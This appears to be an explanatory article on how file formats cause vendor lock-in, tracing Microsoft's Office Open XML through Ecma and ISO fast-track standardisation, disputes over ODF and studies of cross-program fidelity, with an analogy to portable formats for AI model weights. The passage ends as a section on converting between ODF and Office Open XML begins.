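# Open document standards as a precedent for portable AI model formats

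## What is vendor lock-in, and how can a file format cause it?

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost more than a better or cheaper rival would save. Office software is a familiar example. For years Microsoft Word saved documents as .doc files, a format that only Microsoft controlled, and anyone who exchanged documents with other organisations had to deal with it. Microsoft later gave Office a published format, Office Open XML, which the standards body Ecma approved in December 2006 (Helm, *Ecma OKs Office Formats*, 2006).

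AI models are files too, and a business that builds its products on one supplier's model can become locked in in much the same way. One possible remedy is a standard file format, which might free customers to switch suppliers, but might also just give official status to a format that one company still controls. People have been trying this remedy with documents for twenty years.

### An office that could not leave .doc

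In 2004 FN Manufacturing, a company in Columbia, South Carolina, began looking for an alternative to Microsoft Office. Ed Benincasa, who ran its information systems, had users compare Office 2003 with OpenOffice.org, a free suite, and later tried a newer version of OpenOffice and another suite, ThinkFree. The company gave up and upgraded its staff to Office 2003. Page formatting and images had not converted correctly, Benincasa told Donston (2007) in *Microsoft Office Has Pull*, and the firm had to stay compatible with its suppliers and customers.

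File formats mostly explain why a free program lost to one that cost hundreds of dollars a copy. A .doc file holds the text, a binary record of the layout, tables and pictures, and sometimes macros, which are small programs that users write to automate repeated work. If another program misreads part of that record, someone has to find and repair the damage, across an archive that may go back years. In an article in FOSS Force (2026), The Document Foundation, which backs the rival suite LibreOffice and so has a stake in the argument, still blamed Microsoft's formats for the limited spread of open standards.

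The licence was the smaller part of the cost of switching office suites. In May 2002 Sun Microsystems priced StarOffice 6.0, its rival to Microsoft Office, at $75.95, when a new copy of Office listed at $479 and an upgrade at $239. At those prices, an organisation that already had Office would have saved about $163 a copy by choosing StarOffice over the upgrade. *Sun Takes Aim at Office With Low-Priced Staroffice* (Galli, 2002) reports that Gartner put the cost of moving from Office to StarOffice at $1,200 per machine, more than seven times that saving. Rob Perry, an analyst at the Yankee Group, thought that retraining alone would cost more than $400 in lost productivity, and told E-Commerce Times, for *Sun’s StarOffice Launches Renewed Attack on MS Office*, that this was the real obstacle to replacing Office.

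These are analysts' estimates and vary considerably by customer, so the $1,200 is best taken as a rough indication of scale. Testa, a manager, told Datamation that moving to OpenOffice had saved about $400 per workstation because most of the staff were technically minded and taught themselves the new suite. When a Danish trade association published an estimate of what new document formats would cost the government, Adam Lebech of the country's IT agency warned that such estimates need "a lot of assumptions", as CIO reported in *Danish gov't can save by using open office, says study*.

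### Switching costs and network effects

A switching cost is everything a customer pays or loses by changing supplier. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, writes that it arises whenever a buyer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to make it again for another. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish several kinds. Learning costs end once the customer knows both products, so an office that moved from Word to OpenOffice can go back without paying for training again. Transactional costs recur with every switch. Contractual costs, such as a loyalty rebate that the customer forfeits by leaving, exist only because the seller put them in the contract. Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is "seldom absolute", which fits Testa's case.

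Other companies' use of Word was a further problem for FN Manufacturing, and training could not have fixed it. A product has a network effect when it is worth more to each user as more people use it or can exchange files with it. The effect is direct when two offices swap documents, and indirect when a large user base attracts add-ins, templates and consultants that make the product more useful to everybody. Farrell and Klemperer speak of "collective switching costs" because each customer's choice depends on what the others have already chosen.

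Spreadsheet prices from the 1980s give a rough idea of what file exchange was worth to buyers. In *Hedonic price indexes for spreadsheets*, Gandal used 91 yearly listings of spreadsheet programs for IBM-compatible computers, from 1986 to 1991, to estimate how much each feature added to the list price. A program that could exchange files with Lotus 1-2-3, which dominated the market, listed at nearly twice the price of an otherwise similar program that could not. (The coefficient on the logarithm of price is 0.66, and e^0.66 is about 1.93.) Among programs under $200 in the first three years, Lotus-compatible ones also listed for more, averaging $151 against $80 for incompatible ones. Gandal attributes the premium to network effects rather than lock-in, arguing that the market was growing too fast for existing customers' switching costs to matter much.

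In a later study, *Competing Compatibility Standards and Network Externalities in the PC Software Market*, Gandal (1995) compared four file standards for moving data between programs. Only the Lotus standard helped to explain prices. Buyers would apparently pay for file exchange with the leading program, but not much for exchange with others. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, found that spreadsheets with Lotus-style menus cost 46% more on average, which reflects what users had learned rather than file compatibility. Some economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that network effects matter much in general. Klemperer calls that "probably a minority" view, and it is hard to reconcile with the spreadsheet prices.

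### What makes a standard open

A de facto standard is a format that became common through use, without a standards body's approval. The .doc format was one, and *Lost in Translation*, by Shah and Kesan, uses it as an example of a standard that a single company owns. A formal standard is a specification approved by a recognised body such as Ecma or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Either kind of standard may or may not be open.

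Shah and Kesan start by defining an open standard as a specification that is publicly available and that anyone may implement. Massachusetts, which made an early attempt to move its government off .doc, also required that an open community develop the specification and that a standards body affirm it. A company that publishes its format and lets everyone use it, but decides every change by itself, meets the first definition but not the second.

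People also tend to define "open" in the way that suits them. In *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011), Farrell and Simcoe observe that end users call a technology open when it commits the market to future competition between rival platforms. Dominant suppliers usually mean that outsiders may build add-ons for their platform but have no control over it. Standards professionals look for approval by an accredited body, and open-source advocates look for free access to the code. These groups could therefore disagree about whether Office Open XML is open.

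### When a customer switches

Leaving aside differences in quality, a customer gains by switching when

*saving over the contract > conversion + retraining + rebuilt macros and integrations + lost discounts + trouble exchanging files with others*

Integrations are the links between the office suite and other software, such as an invoicing system that fills in Word templates. A file format directly affects the first and last costs in the sum. It may also affect macros and integrations, but much less, because these usually depend on how a particular program behaves.

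Suppose a rival supplier would save an office $500 per seat over a five-year contract. The figures in this example are invented, and for simplicity the office has no discounts to lose and no trouble exchanging files.

| Per seat, over five years (invented figures) | Closed format | Open format |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | $150 | $30 |
| Retraining | $200 | $200 |
| Rebuilt macros and integrations | $300 | $300 |
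| Total cost of switching | $650 | $530 |
| Saving from the rival | $500 | $500 |

The open format cuts the cost of conversion by four fifths, but the customer still stays. Even if conversion were free, switching would cost $500, as much as it would save. This customer will move only if retraining or the integrations become cheaper.

The format decides whether customers switch when the savings are close to the cost of switching. The rival saves this office $100 a year, so the office would recover the cost of leaving a closed format in six and a half years and an open one in a little over five. An office that plans six years ahead would therefore leave the open format but not the closed one. Unlike the cost of leaving, trouble exchanging files recurs for as long as trading partners use the other program, so a longer contract does not spread it out.

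An open format may also benefit a customer who stays. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two sellers have the same cost, c, of serving a buyer who has already bought from one of them and would pay s to switch. The rival cannot profitably charge less than c, so the current supplier can charge just under c + s. The switching cost therefore limits how much more the supplier can charge than its rival. In the invented example, the current supplier charges $500 more than the rival. It could raise its price by almost $150 with a closed format, or almost $30 with an open one, before the customer left. A count of customers who changed supplier would not include this benefit.

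In the same model, however, sellers foresee the later premium and compete for it with cheap introductory offers, so over the whole relationship the buyer pays no more than without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer do not think markets usually work this well, and on balance they expect switching costs to raise prices. Shah and Kesan cite work by Joel West, who found that when open standards weaken lock-in, suppliers try to keep customers through marketing, customer service and product design.

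### Four routes to compatibility

Common formats are hard to get, even if they are good for customers. Farrell and Simcoe describe the problem as a game between two players who each prefer their own technology. Each gets a payoff of B if they use different technologies and C if they settle on the same one, and the player whose technology is chosen gets an extra D. As long as C is larger than B, both do better by agreeing. When D is small, they will settle the choice in a meeting. When D is large, each side fights for its own design. A firm with many existing customers has a particular reason to fight, because it will favour designs that keep those customers' switching costs high.

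They list four ways out. One is a standards war, in which suppliers race for early customers and the market tips towards a winner. This can be quick, but it often leaves one company in control, and it strands buyers of the losing product. Sony put a Blu-ray player in every PlayStation to beat the HD-DVD disc format.

In one model that Farrell and Simcoe discuss, standards committees take longer than markets to settle on a winner but reach agreement more often. A committee usually cannot force anyone to use the standard it approves, so its endorsement mainly signals what others will adopt.

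A dominant firm, a very large customer or a government can end this early by choosing a format. How well that works depends on who chooses and what they stand to gain.

Converters require no agreement, because each side keeps its own system and translates the other's files, usually with some loss. FN Manufacturing got stuck with this approach. Firms can also manipulate conversion by reading their rivals' files well while making their own hard to read, or they can block a converter outright. Nintendo used an encryption chip and the intellectual property behind it to block Atari when Atari tried to let its customers play Nintendo games.

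Real formats mix these routes. Office Open XML began as a dominant firm's decision and then went through formal standards bodies. Farrell and Simcoe report that critics of fast-track approvals like this one worry that users will adopt a proprietary technology "out of a false sense of security". The same worry applies when any AI company offers its own file format as a standard.

### Open formats and open weights

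A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's software adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Running the model requires an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and uses them to compute an answer to a question, roughly as Word turns a .doc file into a page. People can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on machines they own or rent. With other models, customers send requests to the supplier's servers and never receive the file.

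"Open" causes even more confusion with AI models than it did with documents, because it can mean that the file format has a published specification any engine may follow, that the weights are available to download, or that the licence lets people who have the weights use them freely. A company can store its weights in a fully open format but keep them on its own servers, where the format doesn't help its customers. It can offer weights for download in a layout that only its own engine reads properly. It can also publish both the weights and the format under a licence that forbids commercial use. A business that wants to run the same model with another supplier needs the file, an engine that can read it, and a licence that permits that use.

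The comparison with documents fits less well when a customer rents a model over the internet. FN Manufacturing had written and kept its own documents, but it lacked another program that could read them well. A customer who rents a model did not make the weights and does not have them. The customer does own the prompts, the test results and the software built around the model, but in the worked example most of that belongs with the $300 for macros and integrations, a cost the open format did not change.

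## How did Microsoft's document format become an international standard?

A .doc file was more or less a saved copy of what Word held in memory, as Vignoli explains in *The history of the standardisation process of the proprietary OOXML format* (2026). This worked for Word, but programmers outside Microsoft had to work out how Word organised its memory before they could read the file. XML stores the same document as ordinary text, with labels that mark each heading, paragraph or table cell, so outsiders can at least see what the file contains.

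Microsoft began work on XML formats around 2000, according to Vignoli of The Document Foundation, though a timeline by Microsoft's Brian Jones goes back to 1998. Vignoli doubts that Microsoft originally meant to create a public standard, and cites an internal memo in which Bill Gates called letting rival browsers display Office documents very well "one of the most destructive things we could do to the company". The private formats became an ISO standard through eight years of politics.

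### A rival format, and a state that chose it

The OpenDocument Format (ODF), a rival to Microsoft's format, was standardized first. It is a set of XML formats for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OASIS, an industry consortium, approved ODF in May 2005 (Vignoli, 2025, *Relaunching ODF Advocacy as ODF News*). ODF then went to JTC 1, the information technology committee run jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and became an international standard in 2006.

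Hardly anybody objected to the OpenDocument draft, DIS 26300. SC 34, JTC 1's subcommittee for document formats, announced a meeting to settle comments on it in the *DIS 26300 Ballot Resolution Group Meeting Notice* (2006), then cancelled the meeting. Every country that voted had voted yes, as Brown (2007) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting*. But Alex Brown, who later chaired the meeting on Microsoft's format, thought that few if any of them had even glanced at the text.

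In September 2005 Massachusetts adopted a policy that named ODF and PDF as the formats for its official documents. (Vignoli dates the announcement to early 2006.) Microsoft had said it would not support ODF, so the policy could shut Office out of the state government. One state's licences were a small part of Microsoft's sales, but other governments might copy the policy.

Microsoft was probably responding to both the Massachusetts policy and an earlier request from Europe. In May 2004, more than a year before Massachusetts acted, a committee of European governments asked Microsoft to standardise its earlier XML formats. Vignoli treats the Massachusetts policy as the event that pushed Microsoft into standardisation, and the dates partly support this, since Ecma set up a committee for Microsoft's format in the December after the policy.

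In August 2007, Massachusetts, the customer that had started the dispute, revised its policy and added Office Open XML to its list of accepted formats. Only Ecma had approved the format by then, so Microsoft had won the state back before ISO's members finished voting.

### Ecma's approval and the fast track

Microsoft gave Ecma, an industry association, about 2,000 pages of documentation, which a technical committee expanded to about 6,000 within a year. Two Microsoft employees chaired the committee, which also included Apple, Intel, Novell, BP, the British Library and the US Library of Congress. But Ecma had told the committee to keep the standard fully compatible with the formats Microsoft submitted, so its members could explain the design better and fill gaps in it, but could not change it much.

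Ecma's members approved the result as ECMA-376 on 7 December 2006, with only IBM voting against. Two weeks later Ecma sent it to JTC 1 under the "fast track", a procedure for specifications that another organisation has already finished. Normally, experts from several countries draft an ISO standard together and revise it through several rounds. The fast track skips the drafting and goes almost straight to a vote:

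1. National standards bodies have 30 days to report any contradiction with existing standards. This period began on 5 January 2007, and twenty bodies replied.
2. They vote on the text as submitted, over five months, and may attach comments. This ballot ran from 3 April to 2 September 2007.
3. If there are comments to settle, a ballot resolution meeting agrees on changes to the text.
4. Each body that voted then has 30 days to change its vote. There is no new ballot and no further revision.
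5. Members have two months to appeal. If no appeal succeeds, ISO and IEC publish the standard.

These dates come from a memo by the heads of ISO and IEC, Alan Bryden and Aharon Amit, which the technology-law site Groklaw transcribed in *OOXML Appeals* (2008).

To pass, a draft needs at least two thirds of the votes from JTC 1's participating members, the countries that take a full part in its work. No more than a quarter of the votes from all national bodies may be against it. Abstentions are not counted in either calculation.

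Vignoli argues that the fast track suits short, well-tried specifications, not one of 6,000 pages. Google made the same complaint, noting that ODF had received 871 days of review for its 867 pages and that Microsoft's 6,546 pages would need 18 years at that rate. The 18-year figure is mostly rhetoric, since committees do not read one page a day in sequence, but five months was very little time to review a text more than seven times as long as ODF.

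### The ballot of September 2007

The draft failed both tests, according to an ISO release that Cover Pages, an archive of XML news, reproduced as *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). The table compares that result with the one ISO (2008) reported the following April, after the Geneva meeting.

| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | at least 66.66% | 53% | 75% |
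| All national bodies against | at most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Microsoft (2007) stressed that 51 countries, or 74% of those whose votes counted, had supported the format. The draft narrowly failed on that measure, with 18 of 69 votes against, one too many. It fell further short among participating members, where only 17 of the 32 that voted yes or no were in favour and 22 were needed. Britain, France, Japan, China and India all voted no, while the United States and Germany voted yes with comments.

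The votes came with about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. Brazil raised more than sixty technical objections, including non-standard dates and poor support for some languages, according to Vignoli. India objected that the format was incompatible with ODF. France suggested separating a clean core from the features that existed only for old Microsoft files, an idea that later helped rescue the draft.

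### Five days in Geneva

Ecma's editors merged the comments into 1,027 distinct items and responded to each, usually by proposing a change to the text. National bodies had about six weeks to study the responses before they met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008. Brown, a technical director at a Cambridge company, chaired the meeting. It was private, and delegates were there to agree on edits rather than to approve or reject the format. Brown had warned national bodies beforehand that if time ran out and they were unhappy with the outcome, they could respond by voting no.

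The meeting ran out of time. South Africa counted 67 of the 1,027 responses, about 6.5%, as discussed by the delegates. Brazil counted 189 as "addressed", but said the meeting had decided most of these in blocks without discussion, so the two figures are compatible. By Brazil's count, the delegates settled the other 838 responses, or 81.6%, through a default vote at the end.

Under that procedure, each delegation could vote on individual responses and make one blanket choice for the rest. The delegations had less than a day to do this. For the blanket choice, six approved, four disapproved, 18 abstained and four declined to register a choice. That gave the undiscussed changes a majority of six to four, except where delegations had voted on them separately.

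But the majority depended on Brown's decision to let every delegation vote. *Showdown in Geneva*, by the lawyer Andrew Updegrove, whose firm represented OASIS, points out that the blanket votes split four to four among participating members. The ordinary rule for JTC 1 meetings counts only those members, so under it the blanket votes would have carried nothing.

Bryden and Amit answered that the ordinary rule did not apply because this was not a meeting of JTC 1 or SC 34. All 87 bodies that had taken part in the ballot were entitled to attend, and the ordinary rule would have denied some of them a vote. Brown had published the meeting's voting rule in November 2007, when nobody could have known how the votes would split, so it seems unlikely that anyone chose it to get this result. The delegates accepted the default procedure by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions.

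People disagreed about whether the Open XML ballot resolution meeting amounted to a review. Frank Farance, who led the US delegation, expected "hundreds of defects" to remain and had seen nothing like it in 25 years, as Lai (2008) reported in *ISO officials, others dispute Open XML meeting was flawed*. Tim Bray, an XML specialist who attended, wrote in *BRM narrative* (2008) that the delegates had done a lot of good work but that the process was "irretrievably broken". Microsoft titled its own account *The Open XML Ballot Resolution Meeting (BRM) Was An Unqualified Success*.

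Patrick Durusau, who edited the ODF specification, also defended the meeting, although he had not attended it. He told critics that everyone there had been heard, and asked when Microsoft had last listened to outsiders in a public forum about one of its future products. This was a change of mind, since his own US committee had voted against endorsing the format the previous summer.

### Why there are two versions of the standard

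The delegates' most important change was to split the format in two. *Alex Brown's research, AbiWord enhancements* (Microsoft, 2008) describes the result as two types of conformance, Strict and Transitional. Strict leaves out features that exist only to reproduce old Microsoft documents, and Transitional keeps them.

One such feature is VML, an old Microsoft language for describing drawings. An office with twenty years of Word files may need it, because converting the diagrams to a newer language could alter them. A developer writing a new word processor would much rather not support it. The delegates therefore kept VML and similar features in the Transitional version, with a note that "new documents should not use them" and that a later committee might remove them.

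Brown (2010), in *Microsoft Fails the Standards Test*, calls the split between Strict and Transitional the innovation that let the standard pass. Countries that had voted no could now support Strict as the future format, which they expected to control through ISO, and accept Transitional as a record of how old files worked.

This bargain was weak because nobody had to write Strict files. Just before the final count, Chris Capossela, a senior vice-president at Microsoft, promised that its products would support the specification "approved by ISO/IEC", which included Transitional. Two years later Brown complained that the upcoming Office 2010 would write Transitional files, in effect the format that countries had turned down in 2007. Jesper Lund Stocholm, a Danish delegate, replied that Microsoft had not had time to do otherwise, but Rick Jelliffe, an Australian delegate, thought two years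 was plenty.

The old features are still in the standard. The *SC 34 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports that the subcommittee has almost finished the first major revision of parts 1 and 4 in ten years. Part 4 contains the Transitional features.

### Approval and four appeals

National bodies had until 29 March 2008 to change their votes, and on 2 April ISO and IEC announced that enough had done so for the draft to pass both tests. Of the participating members that voted yes or no, 75% were in favour. If 32 members again cast such votes, 24 voted yes, two more than the minimum, and the draft would have failed if three of them had voted no instead.

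Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, all objecting that they had not seen the final text. JTC 1's rules called for the subcommittee to send it out within a month of the meeting, but it had not done so by late May. Bryden and Amit called this complaint "correct but irrelevant", because countries were supposed to decide on the original draft plus the list of agreed edits. That is a fair reading of the rules, but it meant countries approved a standard of several thousand pages without seeing the corrected version in one piece.

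South Africa also argued that JTC 1 should have called a meeting in early 2007 to resolve the alleged contradictions with other standards. This argument was weak because the rule said only that a meeting "may" be held. Its stronger complaint was that the default vote on undiscussed responses amounted to writing Ecma a "blank cheque". Bryden and Amit replied that the ballot resolution meeting had discussed every item that a country named as a priority, and that it was up to the countries to decide, when they voted, whether the outcome was good enough.

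They gave much the same answer to the complaint that reviewers had too much to read in too little time. If a country's vote counts as proof that it had enough time, then any draft that passes has had enough review, and it is hard to see what evidence could have persuaded them otherwise.

The management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals. None won the two-thirds support needed to proceed, according to the 15 August 2008 release in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). On the IEC's board, support for pursuing the appeals ranged from 21% for India's to 36% for South Africa's, according to Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals*. Sweden backed none of the appeals but asked for a review of the fast-track rules, because the same confusion could arise again.

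ISO and IEC published the standard in four parts on 18 November 2008 (Cover Pages, *Publication of ISO/IEC 29500:2008*, 2008). It ran to 7,229 pages and cost 342 Swiss francs (Mackie, *ISO/IEC Publishes Office Open XML Standard*, 2008). Part 1, which sets out the Strict version, took up 5,560 of those pages (ISO catalogue entry, 2008), so even that part alone was more than six times the length of ODF.

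### Did Microsoft pack the committees?

The appeals dealt with procedure in Geneva and at ISO's headquarters. The more serious allegations concern how national committees decided to vote.

In the post of 23 October 2026, Vignoli writes that Italy's committee grew from five members to more than 80 within a few months. The newcomers included several Microsoft partners, a law firm and a public-relations agency, the last two of which worked for Microsoft on other subjects. In Portugal, most of the new members were Microsoft's business partners. Microsoft told Spain's standards body that the government of Andalusia supported the format, but Andalusia denied this. WinFuture's *OOXML-Format* (2026), a German report on the same post, adds Vignoli's estimate that Microsoft's employees and partners on the committees outnumbered everyone else by about ten to one.

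The Document Foundation competes with Microsoft, but other evidence supports part of this account. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee asked two partner companies to join the national committee and vote yes in return for "marketing contributions". Microsoft acknowledged the message and said the employee had broken company policy. It also said it had withdrawn the offer. Norway's committee grew from six or seven members to about 30. Most members wanted to keep the country's no vote in 2008, but the standards body's administrators changed it to a yes.

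It is harder to show that packing committees changed the result. In September 2007 Italy and Spain abstained, and Sweden cast no valid vote because one company had voted more than once. Portugal voted yes, but it was only an observer in JTC 1, so its vote did not count towards the draft's two-thirds test, the one it failed by the wider margin. An abstention may still have helped Microsoft if the committee would otherwise have voted no. Norway matters more because it was a participating member, it switched to yes, and the final margin was only a few votes.

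New members also caused problems in SC 34 after the vote on Microsoft's format. According to Vignoli, Martin Bryan, who ran one of the committee's working groups, complained that they cared only about getting the format approved and that several important procedural votes had failed as a result.

Microsoft replied that its opponents were doing the same thing. It accused IBM of leading a worldwide campaign to stop ISO from even considering the format. Vignoli partly agrees, and blames both companies for filling the committees with "relatives and friends" when they could have improved ODF together. Many national bodies' rules allowed this, since any company that paid or applied could join.

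Official reviews found little wrongdoing. In June 2008 a High Court judge in London rejected a complaint about Britain's change of vote because he saw no arguable breach of the standards body's procedures. Germany's standards body also found no serious breach of the international rules, but concluded that the fast track needed reform. A JTC 1 working group considered reform later in 2008, but the principles it recommended for future meetings closely matched what had happened in Geneva. Updegrove was "startled and dismayed" by the recommendations.

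### The European Commission steps in

The European Commission, unlike ISO, could put legal pressure on Microsoft. In January 2008 it opened an antitrust investigation that covered how well other companies' products could work with Office Open XML. The complaint came from the European Committee for Interoperable Systems, a group of Microsoft's competitors. The Commission also wrote to national standards bodies to ask how they had prepared for the ISO votes.

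By April 2010 Microsoft had given the Commission an undertaking on its file formats. Brown quoted a clause from it in a discussion below *Microsoft Fails the Standards Test*. The clause required Office 2007 to implement ECMA-376 in its .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files, and later versions to implement the ISO standard. Brown took this to cover Office 2010. The clause did not mention Strict or Transitional, so it did not require Microsoft to implement the version that had won over the sceptical countries.

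### What each side wanted from ISO

Governments buy a great deal of office software, and by 2007 several were moving to restrict proprietary formats for public documents. Directions on Microsoft (2007), an analyst firm that follows the company, noted that ISO and IEC standards often gain legal force in participating countries. If a government required an ISO format and ODF was the only one, Office could not then comply. With its own ISO standard, Microsoft could keep selling Office to that government without adopting a rival's format. Bray thought the company wanted ISO approval mainly as "a marketing tool" and would lose interest in the committee after getting it.

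IBM and Sun had commercial reasons to oppose making Microsoft's format a standard, because both backed ODF and sold products that used it. Microsoft's Nicos Tsilas accused IBM and the Free Software Foundation of using "government intervention as a way to compete". The accusation has some merit in IBM's case, though Microsoft was trying to influence the same governments. The US standards agency NIST (2007) thought the federal government should stay neutral unless the draft had an unfixable technical fault.

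Some supporters wanted influence over Microsoft. Durusau admitted that parts of the specification made him "wince", but argued that if countries rejected it, ordinary users, governments and smaller companies would lose their say in the next version. Brown had hoped for something similar from Strict, but by 2010 was complaining that Ecma had stopped trying to improve the text, leaving a handful of national experts to do the work.

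In May 2008, less than two months after the vote, Microsoft announced that Office would also support ODF, and it added that support in a service pack for Office 2007. From then on, Microsoft could offer Office to a government that asked for either standard.

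## Could other programs read and write the standard formats accurately?

A government that wanted to stop using Microsoft Office needed another program that could open its files without damaging them. A published specification makes such a program easier to write, but developers still have to do a lot of work that the specification doesn't cover.

### Inside a .docx file

A .docx file is a ZIP archive, so anyone can see its contents by changing the extension to .zip and opening it. *DOCX Transitional (Office Open XML)*, from the Library of Congress, lists what a minimal file contains. The "word" folder holds the styles and the text, which is in document.xml. Other folders hold properties, such as the name of the program that created the document, and a record of how the parts fit together.

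In document.xml, a bold heading that has to stay on the same page as the paragraph below it looks roughly like this:

```xml
<w:body>
  <w:p>
    <w:pPr><w:keepNext/></w:pPr>
    <w:r>
      <w:rPr><w:b/></w:rPr>
      <w:t>Payment terms</w:t>
    </w:r>
  </w:p>
</w:body>
```

The tag w:p marks a paragraph, w:r marks a run of text with the same formatting, and w:t marks the characters. Paragraph formatting goes in w:pPr and run formatting goes in w:rPr. Here w:b makes the heading bold, and w:keepNext keeps it on the same page as the next paragraph.

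A programmer can find the words "Payment terms" by looking, but keeping that heading on the same page as its paragraph is harder. Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, used the same feature as an example when Microsoft published the specifications of its old binary formats in February 2008. He wrote in *Why are the Microsoft Office file formats so complicated?* (Joel on Software, 2008) that code to read the setting might take a minute to write, but changing a word processor's page layout to obey it might take weeks. Without that change, page breaks move. He was writing about .doc, but the point applies equally to .docx, because Word has the same features whichever format it saves in.

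### What the specification leaves out

A program's old conventions can be hard to work out from a specification. Excel counts dates from 1904 in some files, because the first Mac version followed the Mac's own calendar, and from 1900 in others, because the Windows version had to import Lotus 1-2-3 files. The binary specification described the relevant record only as showing "if the 1904 date system is used". A programmer who had never heard of the two systems could easily produce a spreadsheet with every date wrong by about four years.

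Even when a program reads a file perfectly, the document can look different if the reader's computer lacks the original font. The substitute may have wider letters, which changes where lines and pages break. Macros are a bigger gap, because the ISO standard does not cover VBA, the language used for Office macros. Microsoft documents VBA separately, but a rival program could implement the whole standard and still be unable to run a customer's invoicing macro.

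Suppliers may also add to the format. Part 3 of the standard describes how to add new content to a file and mark it so that programs that do not recognise it can skip it. This lets an old program open a new file. Thorsten Behrens of The Document Foundation complained in the European Commission's article *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML*, from about 2014, that it also lets Microsoft extend the format "almost without limits". Anyone who opens the file in another program may not see the new content.

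Sometimes Office does not follow the specification. Doug Mahugh, who worked on file formats at Microsoft, gave an example in Microsoft's *Interoperability Challenges* in January 2009. PowerPoint measured its grid for lining up objects in units 1,024 times smaller than the standard required, so a developer who followed the standard exactly would get the grid wrong. Different versions of Office may also display the same file differently. Miklos Vajna, a LibreOffice developer, found a file in which Office 2010 drew a green triangle and Office 2007 drew a red one, so LibreOffice's developers had to choose which version to copy.

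ODF had similar problems. Mahugh hid a paragraph in OpenOffice.org, saved the file and opened it in IBM's Symphony, which displayed the paragraph. He also made a scatter plot that seemed to contain different data in the second program, because the ODF specification did not define how to read several series in one chart. A reader replied that ODF did not require a conforming program to support any particular feature.

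### Shah and Kesan's experiment

Shah and Kesan passed documents between programs to find out how much this matters to an ordinary office. They would have preferred a conformance test, which checks that a program does what the specification requires, but nobody had written a complete one for either ODF or Office Open XML. Rob Weir, who worked on ODF at IBM, had estimated that ODF would need 14,000 tests, because each of its 700 pages held about five testable statements and each statement needed about four tests. By the same reckoning, the 6,000 pages of Office Open XML would need 120,000.

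Shah and Kesan instead treated the dominant program for each format as the reference, which meant OpenOffice.org 2.3 for ODF and Word 2007 for both .docx and .doc. In each, they made five test documents from commonly used features. Four covered text formatting, images, tables, and headers and footers, and the fifth covered footnotes, endnotes, comments, tracked changes and a table of contents. They opened the documents in other programs and gave a point for each feature the program reproduced correctly. An image, for example, could earn one point for being there, one for its position and one for its text wrapping.

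The table shows the percentage of features that each program read correctly. A dash means that Shah and Kesan reported no score.

| Program | ODF | .docx | .doc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 2007 | 95% | reference | reference |
| OpenOffice.org | reference | 97% | 98% |
| Apple Pages | – | 96% | 97% |
| WordPerfect | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| KOffice | 80% | – | 81% |
| Google Docs | 78% | – | 73% |
| TextEdit | 37% | 35% | 74% |
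| AbiWord | 32% | – | 55% |

The ODF documents had 148 features, so Word's 95% means that about seven went wrong. That may be fine for a memo, but an office with a large archive has to find out which features went wrong and in which files. The weakest programs lost pictures, footnotes and tables altogether.

Offices need to save documents as well as read them. Shah and Kesan also ran a round-trip test, in which they opened each document in a second program, saved it there and reopened it in the reference program. Word scored 95% on ODF, and OpenOffice.org scored 97% on .docx and 99% on .doc. Google Docs scored higher on the ODF round trip (86%) than on reading, presumably because it saved some features correctly that it had displayed badly. Pages and WordPerfect could read .docx but not write it, so their users could not return an edited copy of a colleague's draft in the same format.

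A document can also look right after a round trip and no longer work properly. For example, an automatic page number may turn into plain text, which looks the same but won't update when someone inserts a page. Shah and Kesan checked for this by scoring five kinds of hidden information, including styles, page numbers and tracked changes, from 0 to 3. OpenOffice.org scored 80% on .docx, while Google Docs scored 20% on ODF and zero on .doc. WordPerfect scored 95% on the .doc round trip but only 47% on hidden information.

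No independent program scored 100% on any format. Only closely related programs, such as Word for Windows and Word for Mac, scored 100% on the round trip. Even then, when Word for Mac first opened one document, it showed a different number of pages than Word for Windows did.

### Why the closed format did best

More alternatives to Word handled .doc well than .docx or ODF, although Microsoft had kept the .doc format to itself for years. OpenOffice.org, Pages and WordPerfect all scored at least 95% on .doc, both for reading and for the round trip. Only OpenOffice.org did as well on .docx, and only in a version from the software company Novell with a special plug-in. Apart from OpenOffice.org and its relatives, every program that scored above 90% on ODF ran inside Microsoft Office, so a government that chose ODF to get away from Microsoft would in practice have been choosing between OpenOffice.org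 and Word.

This result suggests that time and a commercial reason to do the work can matter more than a published specification, not that closing a format helps rivals. Developers had worked on supporting .doc for many years because few customers wanted a word processor that could not open Word files. The .docx format was new by comparison when Shah and Kesan first presented their study in September 2008. They later tested Microsoft's own ODF support, which came out in 2009.

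Shah and Kesan expected the open formats to have only a handful of good programs too, because few developers have the resources to reproduce everything in Word. They concluded that customers are better off with several suppliers of a closed format than with one supplier of an open one, and wanted governments to ask for working independent programs as well as a specification.

The scores are only a rough measure of accuracy. A missing feature counts the same as a misread file, so TextEdit lost points for images although Apple never designed it to handle them. All features have equal weight, and a lost footnote lowers a score as much as a wrong page count. The reference programs may also have departed from the standards, in which case another program could lose points for following the specification correctly. Shah and Kesan tested only word processing, and thought spreadsheets and presentations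 would do worse.

The programs in the 2012 paper are also very old by now, so its results don't show how accurately LibreOffice opens a Word file today. LibreOffice, which grew out of OpenOffice.org, has since improved its handling of Microsoft's files, partly because interested institutions paid for the work. According to the Library of Congress, one group finished a crowd-funded project in 2013 on borders, tables, lists, comments and embedded fonts.

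### Converting between the two standards

Shah and Kesan kept each document in one format, but offices also convert files between formats. In *Document interoperability* (2009), Eckert, Ziesing and Ichionwu of the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin compared how ODF and Office Open XML represent the most important document features, and examined whether a converter could translate them.

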